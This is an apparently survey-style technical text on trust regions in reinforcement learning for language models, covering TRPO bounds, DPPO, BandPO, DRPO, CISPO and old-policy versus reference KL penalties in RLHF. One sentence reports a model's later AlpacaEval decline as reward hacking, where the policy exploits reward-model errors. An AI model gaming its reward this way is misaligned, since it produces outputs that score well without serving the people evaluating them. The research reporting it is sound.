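Because TRPO's original bound is infinite without discounting, Qi and colleagues derived a replacement in February 2026 for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L'(\pi)-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies at the token position where it is greatest. The surrogate for the improvement is

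$$L'(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t-1)\Big],$$

where the ratio $r_t$ has the behaviour policy in its denominator. It has the same gradient as the unclipped PPO objective, apart from the baseline that the advantage subtracts to reduce noise.

As in TRPO's proof, the surrogate's error comes from pairs of changes, one at a token and another at a later token. There are $T(T-1)/2$ such pairs, and each adds at most $4\xi (D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max})^2$ to the error.

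The penalty grows quickly with length. At 1,000 tokens and a largest reward of 1, it stays below 0.1 only if the total variation is below about 0.0002 at every token. The bound can still guarantee some improvement at larger distances, because the surrogate may rise by up to $2\xi T D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$. Beyond about 0.001, the penalty exceeds any possible gain in the surrogate.

Qi and colleagues also proved a bound whose penalty is $4\xi$ times the total variation summed over an average response. It avoids the factor of $T^2$ and, as they point out, is tighter for long responses. The bound limits how far performance can fall, but it cannot guarantee improvement, because the surrogate can rise by at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, which is half the penalty.

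Li, Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about length. For a response of 4,096 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token, the standard bound allows an error of 1,677. They derived tighter bounds. If the two policies also differ little over the whole response, the best of these bounds allows an error of 4.1, which is still about four times the largest possible reward.

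### Clipping as an estimate from one token

Total variation has a simple relation to the probability ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\mu}\big[\,|r_t-1|\,\big].$$

When PPO tests whether $|r_t-1|$ exceeds $\epsilon$, it uses one sampled token to estimate the distance between two distributions over the whole vocabulary. Qi and colleagues argue that this estimate is too noisy for vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, most of which are very improbable in any given context.

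They give an example with two tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO stops the update, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the allowed range, so PPO permits the update although 0.19 has moved, about 19 times as much as for the first token.

Low-probability tokens are sampled often enough for clipping's effect on them to matter. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 7.8 per cent of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues found that clipping in mathematical training affected numbers, symbols, and words that structure an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since".

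They then removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a small Qwen model learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens, an extreme form of Clip-Higher, did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit gave fast early progress, but performance later dropped as the model's entropy collapsed, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Removing both limits worked best. Clip-Higher is meant to let promising rare tokens become more probable, but in this experiment, allowing training to suppress rare tokens in bad responses contributed more to speed.

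### Divergence thresholds

Qi and colleagues' alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's test of direction and replaces its test of distance. It multiplies each token's term $r_t\hat A_t$ by a mask:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_t(r_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$D_t$ is the total variation or KL divergence between the behaviour policy and the current policy at that position, and $\delta$ is the threshold. Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much memory, so DPPO approximates $D_t$ in one of two ways.

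The binary approximation groups all tokens except the sampled one, so total variation becomes the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, $|\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi(y_t\mid s_t)|$. The top-K approximation tracks the 20 most probable tokens and the sampled token, and groups the rest. Neither can exceed the true divergence, but both can underestimate it. If the sampled token stays at probability 0.1 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the true total variation is 0.7. The binary approximation gives zero, but the top-K approximation would detect the change. In one training run, the 20 most probable tokens accounted for 99.4 per cent of the probability at the start and 99.9 per cent after 100 steps.

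With the binary approximation, each threshold translates into a range of probabilities within which a token's gradient stays active:

| Old probability | Ratio clipping, $\epsilon=0.2$ | Total variation, $\delta=0.15$ | Total variation, $\delta=0.2$ | KL divergence, $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008–0.00012 | 0–0.15 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.064–0.096 | 0–0.23 | 0–0.28 | 0.02–0.19 |
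| 0.80 | 0.64–0.96 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.60–1 | 0.66–0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.79–1 | 0.84–1 | 0.79–1 | 0.92–1 |

DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change far more than clipping does. Whether it is stricter with probable tokens depends on the threshold. In Qi and colleagues' example, a total variation threshold of 0.15 or a KL threshold of 0.05 blocks a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80. A total variation threshold of 0.2 allows it, and at that threshold DPPO never limits decreases in a token's probability more strictly than clipping does.

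All these thresholds are far outside the region where the theory guarantees improvement. If the total variation at some position were 0.15, the penalty for a 1,000-token response would be about 45,000, while the maximum reward is 1. The bound motivates measuring total variation, but the choice of threshold is based on experiments.

### Tests of DPPO

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 per cent accuracy. In each round, they collected eight responses to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. Even at the low learning rates usual for language models, training with no limit on the policy's movement collapsed as the gap between the training and inference software widened. DPPO kept the gap small and reached nearly perfect rewards.

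To find the cause of the collapse, they went back to the unlimited method and blocked only updates on tokens that came from below-average responses and whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of updates, yet blocking them stabilised training. Blocking only the updates on tokens whose probability had fallen by 0.8 or more did not. They argue that strongly penalising tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages what it has already learned.

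Ordinary clipping measured from the behaviour policy would also have blocked all of these updates, because a fall of 0.5 or more leaves a ratio of 0.5 or less. The experiment is good evidence that some limit is necessary, but it does not favour a divergence threshold over ratio clipping.

The larger comparison covered five training configurations based on Qwen models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, using about 13,000 mathematics problems. In all five, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with better scores on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. GRPO collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. DPPO also beat versions of the rival methods that used routing replay, which reduces the mismatch by reusing in training the experts chosen during generation. The binary and top-K approximations performed about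 equally well.

Most of the total-variation runs in this comparison used a threshold of 0.2, so their advantage over GRPO cannot have come from stricter limits on how far the probability of likely tokens could fall. They more likely did better because the probabilities of rare tokens had more room to change, which is consistent with the experiment that removed clipping for rare tokens.

DPPO also did better than GRPO when a learned reward model supplied the rewards. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward after 150 steps was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares responses with those of another model, the length-adjusted win rate was 80.9 per cent for DPPO, 77.1 for GRPO and 59.4 for the initial model. By step 450 DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval, even though DPPO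 limits each step. Qi and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

### Which policy belongs at the centre

When Hilton and colleagues separated the old policy's two roles in PPO, they wrote the result as a decoupled objective:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

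The correction for data from another policy uses the behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$, and clipping uses a recent "proximal" policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which marks the centre of the trust region. The argument for using two policies is that the limit on updates is there only to control how fast the policy changes, so the behaviour policy is irrelevant to it. The accompanying video-game experiments with stale data supported this view.

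Language-model libraries often use the decoupled objective to deal with the training-inference mismatch. The training software recomputes the old policy's probabilities for every response and clips against these instead of the probabilities recorded during generation. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, a PPO variant that clipped against recomputed probabilities collapsed, and so did DPPO when they centred its trust region on the recomputed policy and changed nothing else. They concluded that the region must be centred on the behaviour policy, which also avoids the recomputation and reduces training computation by about 25 per cent.

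In Hilton and colleagues' games, the behaviour policy was the same network from a fixed number of rounds earlier, and the correction handled the difference well. In the language-model test, the mismatch came from software and grew during training. Ratios against recomputed probabilities start at 1 in every round, however much the two programs disagree, so clipping these ratios does not limit the growth.

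TRPO's argument supports Qi and colleagues on the theoretical point, because its surrogate uses data from the behaviour policy and its bound measures distance from that policy. Hilton and colleagues instead justify their limit as an approximation to the natural gradient, and any recent policy works for that purpose. Even in their experiments, centring the region on the behaviour policy slowed learning when the data were slightly stale but made training more stable when they were very stale. However, the direct test of where to centre the region in language models used one small model, at a numerical precision chosen to expose instability.

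### Masking whole responses

DPPO and PPO discard individual tokens, but Li, Liu and colleagues object that this leaves the distance between the two policies unchanged. If the policies differ greatly at one position, the surrogate is unreliable for the entire response, even when the algorithm ignores the gradient from the token at that position. Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards the whole response if the KL divergence at any position exceeds a threshold.

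They acknowledge that masking does little for the guarantee, because the bound requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context the policy could reach. Masking removes responses only when this requirement fails, in which case the bound does not apply to the remaining responses. They recommend using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70 per cent. They also derived a guarantee that does not require the divergence to be below the threshold in every context, but its penalty includes the share of rejected responses.

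Masking whole responses also discards long responses more often than short ones. If every token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 90 per cent of 1,000-token responses would be kept, but only 37 per cent of 10,000-token responses. Li, Liu and colleagues propose length-adjusted versions to reduce this bias.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, masking with a threshold on either the largest or the average divergence stabilised training and steadily improved AIME 2025 scores. When both thresholds were doubled, neither worked alone, but the combination did. The limit on the largest divergence caught isolated jumps, and the limit on the average caught gradual drift.

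### Changing the width of the range

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps clipping but sets each token's range to the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy within a divergence limit could give it. It responds to the same complaint about rare tokens. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.08 can gain only 0.016 before clipping stops it. Letting it gain 0.4 would require an $\epsilon$ of 5, which would place no upper limit on a token at 0.8. Under KL divergence, BandPO's ranges are the same as those DPPO's binary version allows, so the last column of the table of ranges describes both methods.

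Li, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher with BandPO than with GRPO, and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with Clip-Higher. When they widened BandPO's range for probable tokens to match Clip-Higher's, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models, so tighter control of probable tokens contributed to the improvement in these experiments.

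Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, point out that a fixed clipping range sets the same limits for a rare correct answer to a hard problem as for a routine correct answer to an easy one. If training maximises advantage minus a KL penalty toward the old policy, the best new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{A/\lambda}$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Responses with larger advantages should therefore move further. Their method sets the upper limit on token ratios according to how many responses in the group are correct, regardless of the token's probability. In a group of eight, the limit for a correct response is 1.28 if it is the only one, about 1.25 if four are correct, and 1.2 if all are.

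Most of their experiments clipped one average ratio per response instead of one ratio per token. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 44.0 per cent on AIME 2024 with their method and 41.3 per cent with a fixed clipping range. Their method and BandPO address different faults in fixed clipping, and both diagnoses could be right.

### Smooth penalties and CISPO

A hard limit switches a token's gradient off abruptly and does nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's mask with a quadratic penalty in a method called Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). For a token that is moving away from the behaviour policy, the penalty multiplies the gradient by

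$$1-\frac{|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$, a change of 0.1 halves the gradient, a change of 0.2 reduces it to zero, and a change of 0.3 reverses it at half strength. The paper attributes most of DRPO's benefit to this reversal. It reports a threshold of 12.5 for the main experiments. If that number is $\delta$, the gradient's multiplier could never fall below 0.92 and the gradient would never reverse, so 12.5 may be the penalty's coefficient instead.

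DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six of Yao and colleagues' settings. Simple Policy Optimization, an earlier method that applies a similar penalty to the ratio, often failed in low-precision training, where the software mismatch is larger. *TROLL* (2025) enforces the limit more exactly by replacing clipping with a differentiable projection that moves each token distribution back inside the trust region. Yao and colleagues note that this requires solving an optimisation problem for every token.

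CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, keeps the gradient of every token and caps only the ratio that multiplies it, at 3 in Qi and colleagues' stability test. The policy therefore continues to learn from a rare but useful token however far that token's probability has moved. The cap limits the strength of each token's update but does not stop the policy from moving steadily away from the behaviour policy. CISPO collapsed in the stability test, earlier than the same method without a cap, and again on a 30-billion-parameter base model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cap biases training because it mostly weakens updates to rare tokens, which have the most variable ratios.

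### Conflicting results

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a limit is necessary. Qi and colleagues saw training collapse without one. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, training with no limit sometimes did very well, and adding a hard mask or a ratio limit could make it worse. But without a limit, performance dropped in three of six settings, including one where accuracy fell from 25 to 17 per cent. Li, Liu and colleagues found that training was less stable with PPO's clipping than without it. These results are compatible if a poorly chosen limit can be worse than none, but they rule out the claim that any trust region helps.

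Results also differ on which divergence measure works best. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* reports the best results with a KL limit that weights each token's contribution by its probability. Average scores were 50 per cent higher in mathematics and 14 per cent higher in coding than with PPO-style clipping. Yao and colleagues, however, found that KL penalties did worse than their own penalty. The results may differ because a clipping rule uses the divergence only to decide when to stop, whereas a penalty adds the divergence's gradient to the update. The gradient of a KL penalty depends on the same unstable ratios that DPPO was designed to avoid.

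Researchers disagree even about how practical the top-K approximation is. Qi and colleagues describe its overhead as negligible, while *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* reports prohibitive memory use and a threshold that was very hard to tune. Zhou and colleagues used the approximation successfully to refine DPPO's test of an update's direction. Their test predicts whether an update will increase the divergence across all the tracked tokens, while DPPO's checks only whether the sampled token's ratio moves away from 1. The two tests agreed for most tokens outside the region. Where they disagreed, 34.2 per cent of the updates kept by the new test increased the divergence, compared with 36.9 per cent of those kept by the old one.

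Nearly all of this evidence comes from models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, most of them from the Qwen family, trained on competition mathematics. Penghui Qi, first author of the DPPO paper, also co-wrote the papers on DRPO and predictive masks, so those papers' support for divergence thresholds is not independent. BandPO provides some separate support, since a different group found that nearly the same ranges worked better than fixed clipping.

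## A limit on the step or a limit on the destination: old policy and reference policy compared

Ratio clipping and divergence thresholds limit how far a policy moves in one round. The limit is then re-centred on the updated policy, so the next round can move it just as far again. RLHF's reference penalty usually stays centred on the same policy for the whole run. Both limits can be KL penalties, with weight $\lambda$ toward the old policy and $\beta$ toward the reference policy, but the old-policy penalty controls how fast the policy moves during training, while the reference penalty controls where it ends up.

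We can show this exactly in a simple case where a whole response is one action, the reward is fixed, and every round reaches the true maximum of its objective.

### The optimum with a fixed reference

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective can take a different form. Writing the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combining it with the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

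$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ does not depend on the trained policy, and the last KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference policy gives two possible responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of $e/(e+1)=0.731$. With $\beta=10$ this probability is 0.525, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.99995.

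Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without knowing the scale of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early RLHF experiment, rescaled its reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses.

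Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret $\pi^*$ as the result of updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because expected reward does not account for variety.

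The penalty also limits how likely a rare response can become. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference policy produces the good response once in a million attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy produces it only 2.2 per cent of the time.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. $Z$ then cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. PPO-based RLHF instead approaches $\pi^*$ through many small updates.

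### Repeated steps from the old policy

Replacing the reference policy with the old policy $\pi_k$, and $\beta$ with $\lambda$, gives the best policy for a single round:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

The next round multiplies the new probabilities by the same factor. After $k$ rounds from a starting policy $\pi_0$,

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\lambda}.$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference $\pi_0$ with $\beta=\lambda/k$. Ten rounds with $\lambda=1$ give the same policy as a single optimisation with $\beta=0.1$. With more rounds, the equivalent $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, and the policy approaches the collapsed policy that Korbak and colleagues describe.

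In the two-response example with $\lambda=1$, the better response's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731, 0.881, 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993 over five rounds. With $\lambda=10$, it takes 50 rounds to reach 0.993. A stronger old-policy penalty slows the policy's movement but doesn't change the limit it approaches.

Limiting the KL divergence of each step also doesn't limit the total divergence to the sum of the steps' divergences. The divergences of the five steps sum to 0.23, but the final policy's divergence from the starting policy is 0.65.

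Neu and colleagues derived the same multiplicative update for an exact version of TRPO, with the advantage in place of the reward. For whole responses, the advantage and the reward give the same result because they differ only by the prompt's average reward, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A hard KL limit also leads to this update, but the effective $\lambda$ varies between rounds, so the exponent is the reward times the sum of $1/\lambda$ over the rounds.

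Gradually increasing $\lambda$ can keep the policy from collapsing only if the sum of $1/\lambda$ over all rounds stays finite. If $\lambda$ starts at 1 and doubles every round, the sum approaches 2 and the better response's probability levels off at 0.881. Tomar and colleagues reduced $1/\lambda$ steadily from 1 to 0 over a run of fixed length. With a fixed reward, this gives an exponent about half as large as a constant $\lambda=1$ would, so a longer run still moves the policy further.

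Limiting the length of training thus acts like a penalty on distance from the reference policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL distance as an implicit form of KL regularisation, and cites experiments in which an explicit penalty made little difference compared with stopping early.

### Which penalty allows the maximum reward

The same distinction holds in problems with many states. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proved that a fixed penalty changes the optimal policy and bounded how much this can reduce the reward. For a KL penalty toward a uniform policy over $n$ actions, the loss is at most $\beta\log n/(1-\gamma)$. The two-response example has no later steps, so $\gamma=0$ and the bound is 0.693. The actual loss is $1-0.731=0.269$.

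Geist and colleagues then replaced the fixed penalty with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With exact calculations, the average loss over $K$ rounds, measured against the best policy for the original problem, falls in proportion to $1/K$. In the example with $\lambda=1$, the average loss after five rounds is 0.092, below the bound of 0.139. Because their result concerns an average, they suggest keeping the best policy found so far instead of the last one.

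A fixed penalty does allow a faster convergence guarantee. For mirror descent, Tomar and colleagues cite a rate of order $1/K$, up to logarithmic factors, when the problem itself includes an entropy penalty, compared with $1/\sqrt{K}$ when it doesn't. But the policy then converges to the optimum of the penalised problem, which differs from that of the original.

Neu and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the largest reward was furthest from the start. The algorithms had to learn the effects of moves from 500 rounds of 500 samples each. A method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed penalty weight did not find the best policy at any weight they tried. Methods with an old-policy penalty sometimes found it at intermediate weights. Every method performed poorly with very strong penalties and settled too early on the reward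 of 50 with very weak ones.

The experiment also included dual averaging, which keeps the reference fixed but weakens its penalty as training continues. It did slightly better than most of the old-policy methods. The closed form helps explain why the two approaches are so similar. If the reward is fixed and the reference penalty has weight $\lambda/k$ in round $k$, dual averaging produces exactly the same policies as old-policy steps with weight $\lambda$. The policy can therefore reach the maximum reward even with a fixed reference, provided the penalty's weight falls to zero.

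Neu and colleagues concluded that a fixed reference with a fixed weight is a bad choice. That follows for their grid world, where the reward was the true objective and the reference policy moved at random. In RLHF, the reward is an estimate and the reference policy already writes good text, so stopping short of the maximum reward may be desirable.

### Both penalties at once

With both penalties, each round maximises

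$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied this update under the name magnetic mirror descent, where the "magnet" is the reference policy. Its solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\lambda+\beta}}\;e^{\frac{r(y)}{\lambda+\beta}}.$$

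The first two factors form a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two policies' log probabilities. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reference policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this gives the method of Tomar and colleagues.

Training stops changing the policy when $\pi_{k+1}=\pi_k$. Substituting the same policy $\pi$ for both and collecting its powers on one side gives

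$$\pi(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\lambda+\beta}}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\lambda+\beta}}\,e^{\frac{r(y)}{\lambda+\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is $\pi^*$ again, and $\lambda$ has dropped out. In each round, the gap between the policy's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two responses' probabilities) and those of $\pi^*$ shrinks by a factor of $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$. The old-policy penalty therefore changes only the speed. The table gives the better response's probability in the two-response example:

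| Round | Reference only, $\beta=1$ | Old policy only, $\lambda=1$ | Both, $\beta=1$, $\lambda=1$ | Both, $\beta=1$, $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.679 | 0.589 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.706 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.719 | 0.643 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| 20 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.729 |

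When both penalties are present, the starting policy does not affect the final result. If training began at 0.95 with the same reference and $\beta=\lambda=1$, the probability would fall to 0.878, then 0.815, and continue down to 0.731. With only an old-policy penalty, it would rise from 0.95 toward 1.

The second column reaches the optimum in one round, so in this idealised case the old-policy penalty only causes delay. The penalty helps when estimates of the reward or advantage are accurate only near the old policy, which is the situation TRPO's argument addresses. That argument gives no reason to prefer one final policy to another.

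Le, George and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, combined a penalty toward the old policy with one toward a learned mixture of stored past policies. They wanted to prevent a poor old policy from holding back the next one. Both the old policy and the mixture change during training, so using them as anchors does not fix a destination. The method had the best average score on three simple control tasks, but its margins over the closest competitors were smaller than the variation between runs.

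In the two-response example, suppose the second anchor were the policy from five rounds before the old one. With both weights set to 1, the log-odds would eventually rise by one seventh per round, compared with 1 per round under the old-policy penalty alone. The policy would still approach collapse, but more slowly.

### The two anchors in classic RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues used both kinds of anchor when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. They trained it with PPO, whose clipping limits movement from the old policy, and subtracted a penalty for distance from the starting model from the reward:

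$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For the style tasks, PPO made four passes over each batch of 1,024 responses. It replaced the old policy with each new batch, about 2,000 times in a run of two million responses, while the reference policy never changed. Clipping alone would have done little to limit how far the policy moved over the whole run. With PPO's typical upper limit of 1.2, a rare token can become ten times as probable in 13 batches without exceeding the limit in any of them.

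Sokota and colleagues proved that subtracting one penalty from the reward and enforcing the other through the optimiser is equivalent, apart from the step size, to the update with two KL penalties. If the penalty in the reward is evaluated at the old policy and the old-policy step has a weight of $\lambda+\beta$, the result is the geometric mixture above. The equivalence is exact for a KL penalty toward the old policy. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the KL-penalised version of PPO takes this kind of mirror descent step.

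Clipping leaves the destination, $\pi^*$, unchanged in the exact case. At $\pi^*$, the penalised reward $R$ is the same for every response. In the two-response example, it is $1-\log(0.731/0.5)=0.620$ for the better response and $0-\log(0.269/0.5)=0.620$ for the worse one. Every advantage is therefore zero, so the update is zero with or without clipping.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the reference penalty. It encourages varied responses, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it helps keep the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges were not asked to assess. The second reason resembles the argument for a trust region, because the reward model's first training data came from the starting model. But a reward model can be wrong even about the reference policy's own responses, whereas TRPO's surrogate is accurate at the old policy.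 TRPO's theorem also does not bound how a reward model's error grows with distance from the reference policy.

The reference penalty often allows much more movement than clipping does in one round. When training a model for positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence of 10 from the starting model. Responses were 24 tokens long, so at that target a typical token was about 1.5 times as probable as under the starting model, and a typical whole response was about 22,000 times as probable.

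### Where the exact results fail

In theory, $\beta$ alone determines the final policy, but this assumes that optimisation runs to completion. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2 per cent per batch, to reach a chosen divergence.

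They also measured how close training came to the optimum. For a smaller model with a sentiment classifier as its reward, they estimated the optimal reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, the trained policies earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap. When a run stops early, the final policy depends on $\lambda$, the learning rate and the number of rounds.

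**Sampled data.** The formulas adjust the probability of every possible response, but training uses only sampled responses. A one-in-a-million response has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 samples, so it may never appear in training, even if $\pi^*$ would often produce it. The same problem limited Ziegler and colleagues' estimate of the optimum, which required too much computation at large divergences.

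**Limited model classes.** A language model cannot adjust the probability of each response separately, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Korbak and colleagues note that $\pi^*$ may lie outside the set of policies that the model can represent. The optimum is then the representable policy with the smallest KL divergence to $\pi^*$, but gradient training may not find it. Old-policy steps face the same problem in every round. Tomar and colleagues took several gradient updates per round, which only approximate the exact step. With such approximations, the final policy can depend on the intermediate policies. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that even sampling exactly from a geometric mixture of policies is hard in practice.

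**The direction of the KL divergence.** The exponential formulas hold only when the trained policy comes first in the divergence. With TRPO's reverse order and $\lambda=1$, the first step in the two-response example would reach 0.707 instead of 0.731. The two orders give nearly the same result for small steps, and repeated steps with TRPO's order still approach the highest-reward response.

In online RLHF, engineers retrain the reward model as the policy improves, and each retraining changes $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run. For news summaries, human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model in 65 per cent of comparisons, but retraining made no clear difference for the style tasks.

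If the reward in round $j$ is $r_j$, old-policy steps add all the rewards together with equal weight:

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r_1(y)+\dots+r_k(y))/\lambda}.$$

Random errors partly cancel in this sum, but a systematic error remains until later rewards outweigh it. With both penalties, the influence of each past reward is multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ every round. Suppose a faulty reward model favours the worse response for five rounds before engineers correct it. With only an old-policy penalty and $\lambda=1$, the better response's probability falls to 0.007 and takes five corrected rounds to return to 0.5. With both penalties and $\beta=\lambda=1$, it falls to 0.275, then rises to 0.504 after one corrected round and 0.680 after three.

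The reward can also change because the policy does, as when a response's score is its chance of beating a response from the current policy. This approach can handle cyclic preferences, and it makes training resemble a game in which the policy plays against itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that with standard methods the policy can circle the equilibrium, the policy that no alternative beats on average, without settling there. Its method starts each step from a geometric mixture of the old and reference policies and uses that mixture as the opponent. With suitably shrinking steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium of the penalised game falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds.

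In such games $\lambda$ can affect whether the policy converges, as well as how fast. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the old and reference policies weights that sum to 1. In the notation used here, its convergence proof requires $\lambda\ge 1/(4\beta)$, so a weaker reference penalty requires smaller steps. With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda$ must be at least 2.5, and at 2.5 the guaranteed reduction in divergence is about 4 per cent per round. However, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* shows that the policy converges even without an old-policy penalty if preferences come close enough to fitting a single scale.

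All the results for two penalties assume that the reference policy and its weight stay fixed. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains policies for games with hidden information, uses a fixed uniform reference and PPO-style clipping, so its policy will remain some distance from the unpenalised equilibrium. The paper reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the reference policy changes or its penalty weakens during training.

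## Does the fixed reference in DPO act as a trust region?

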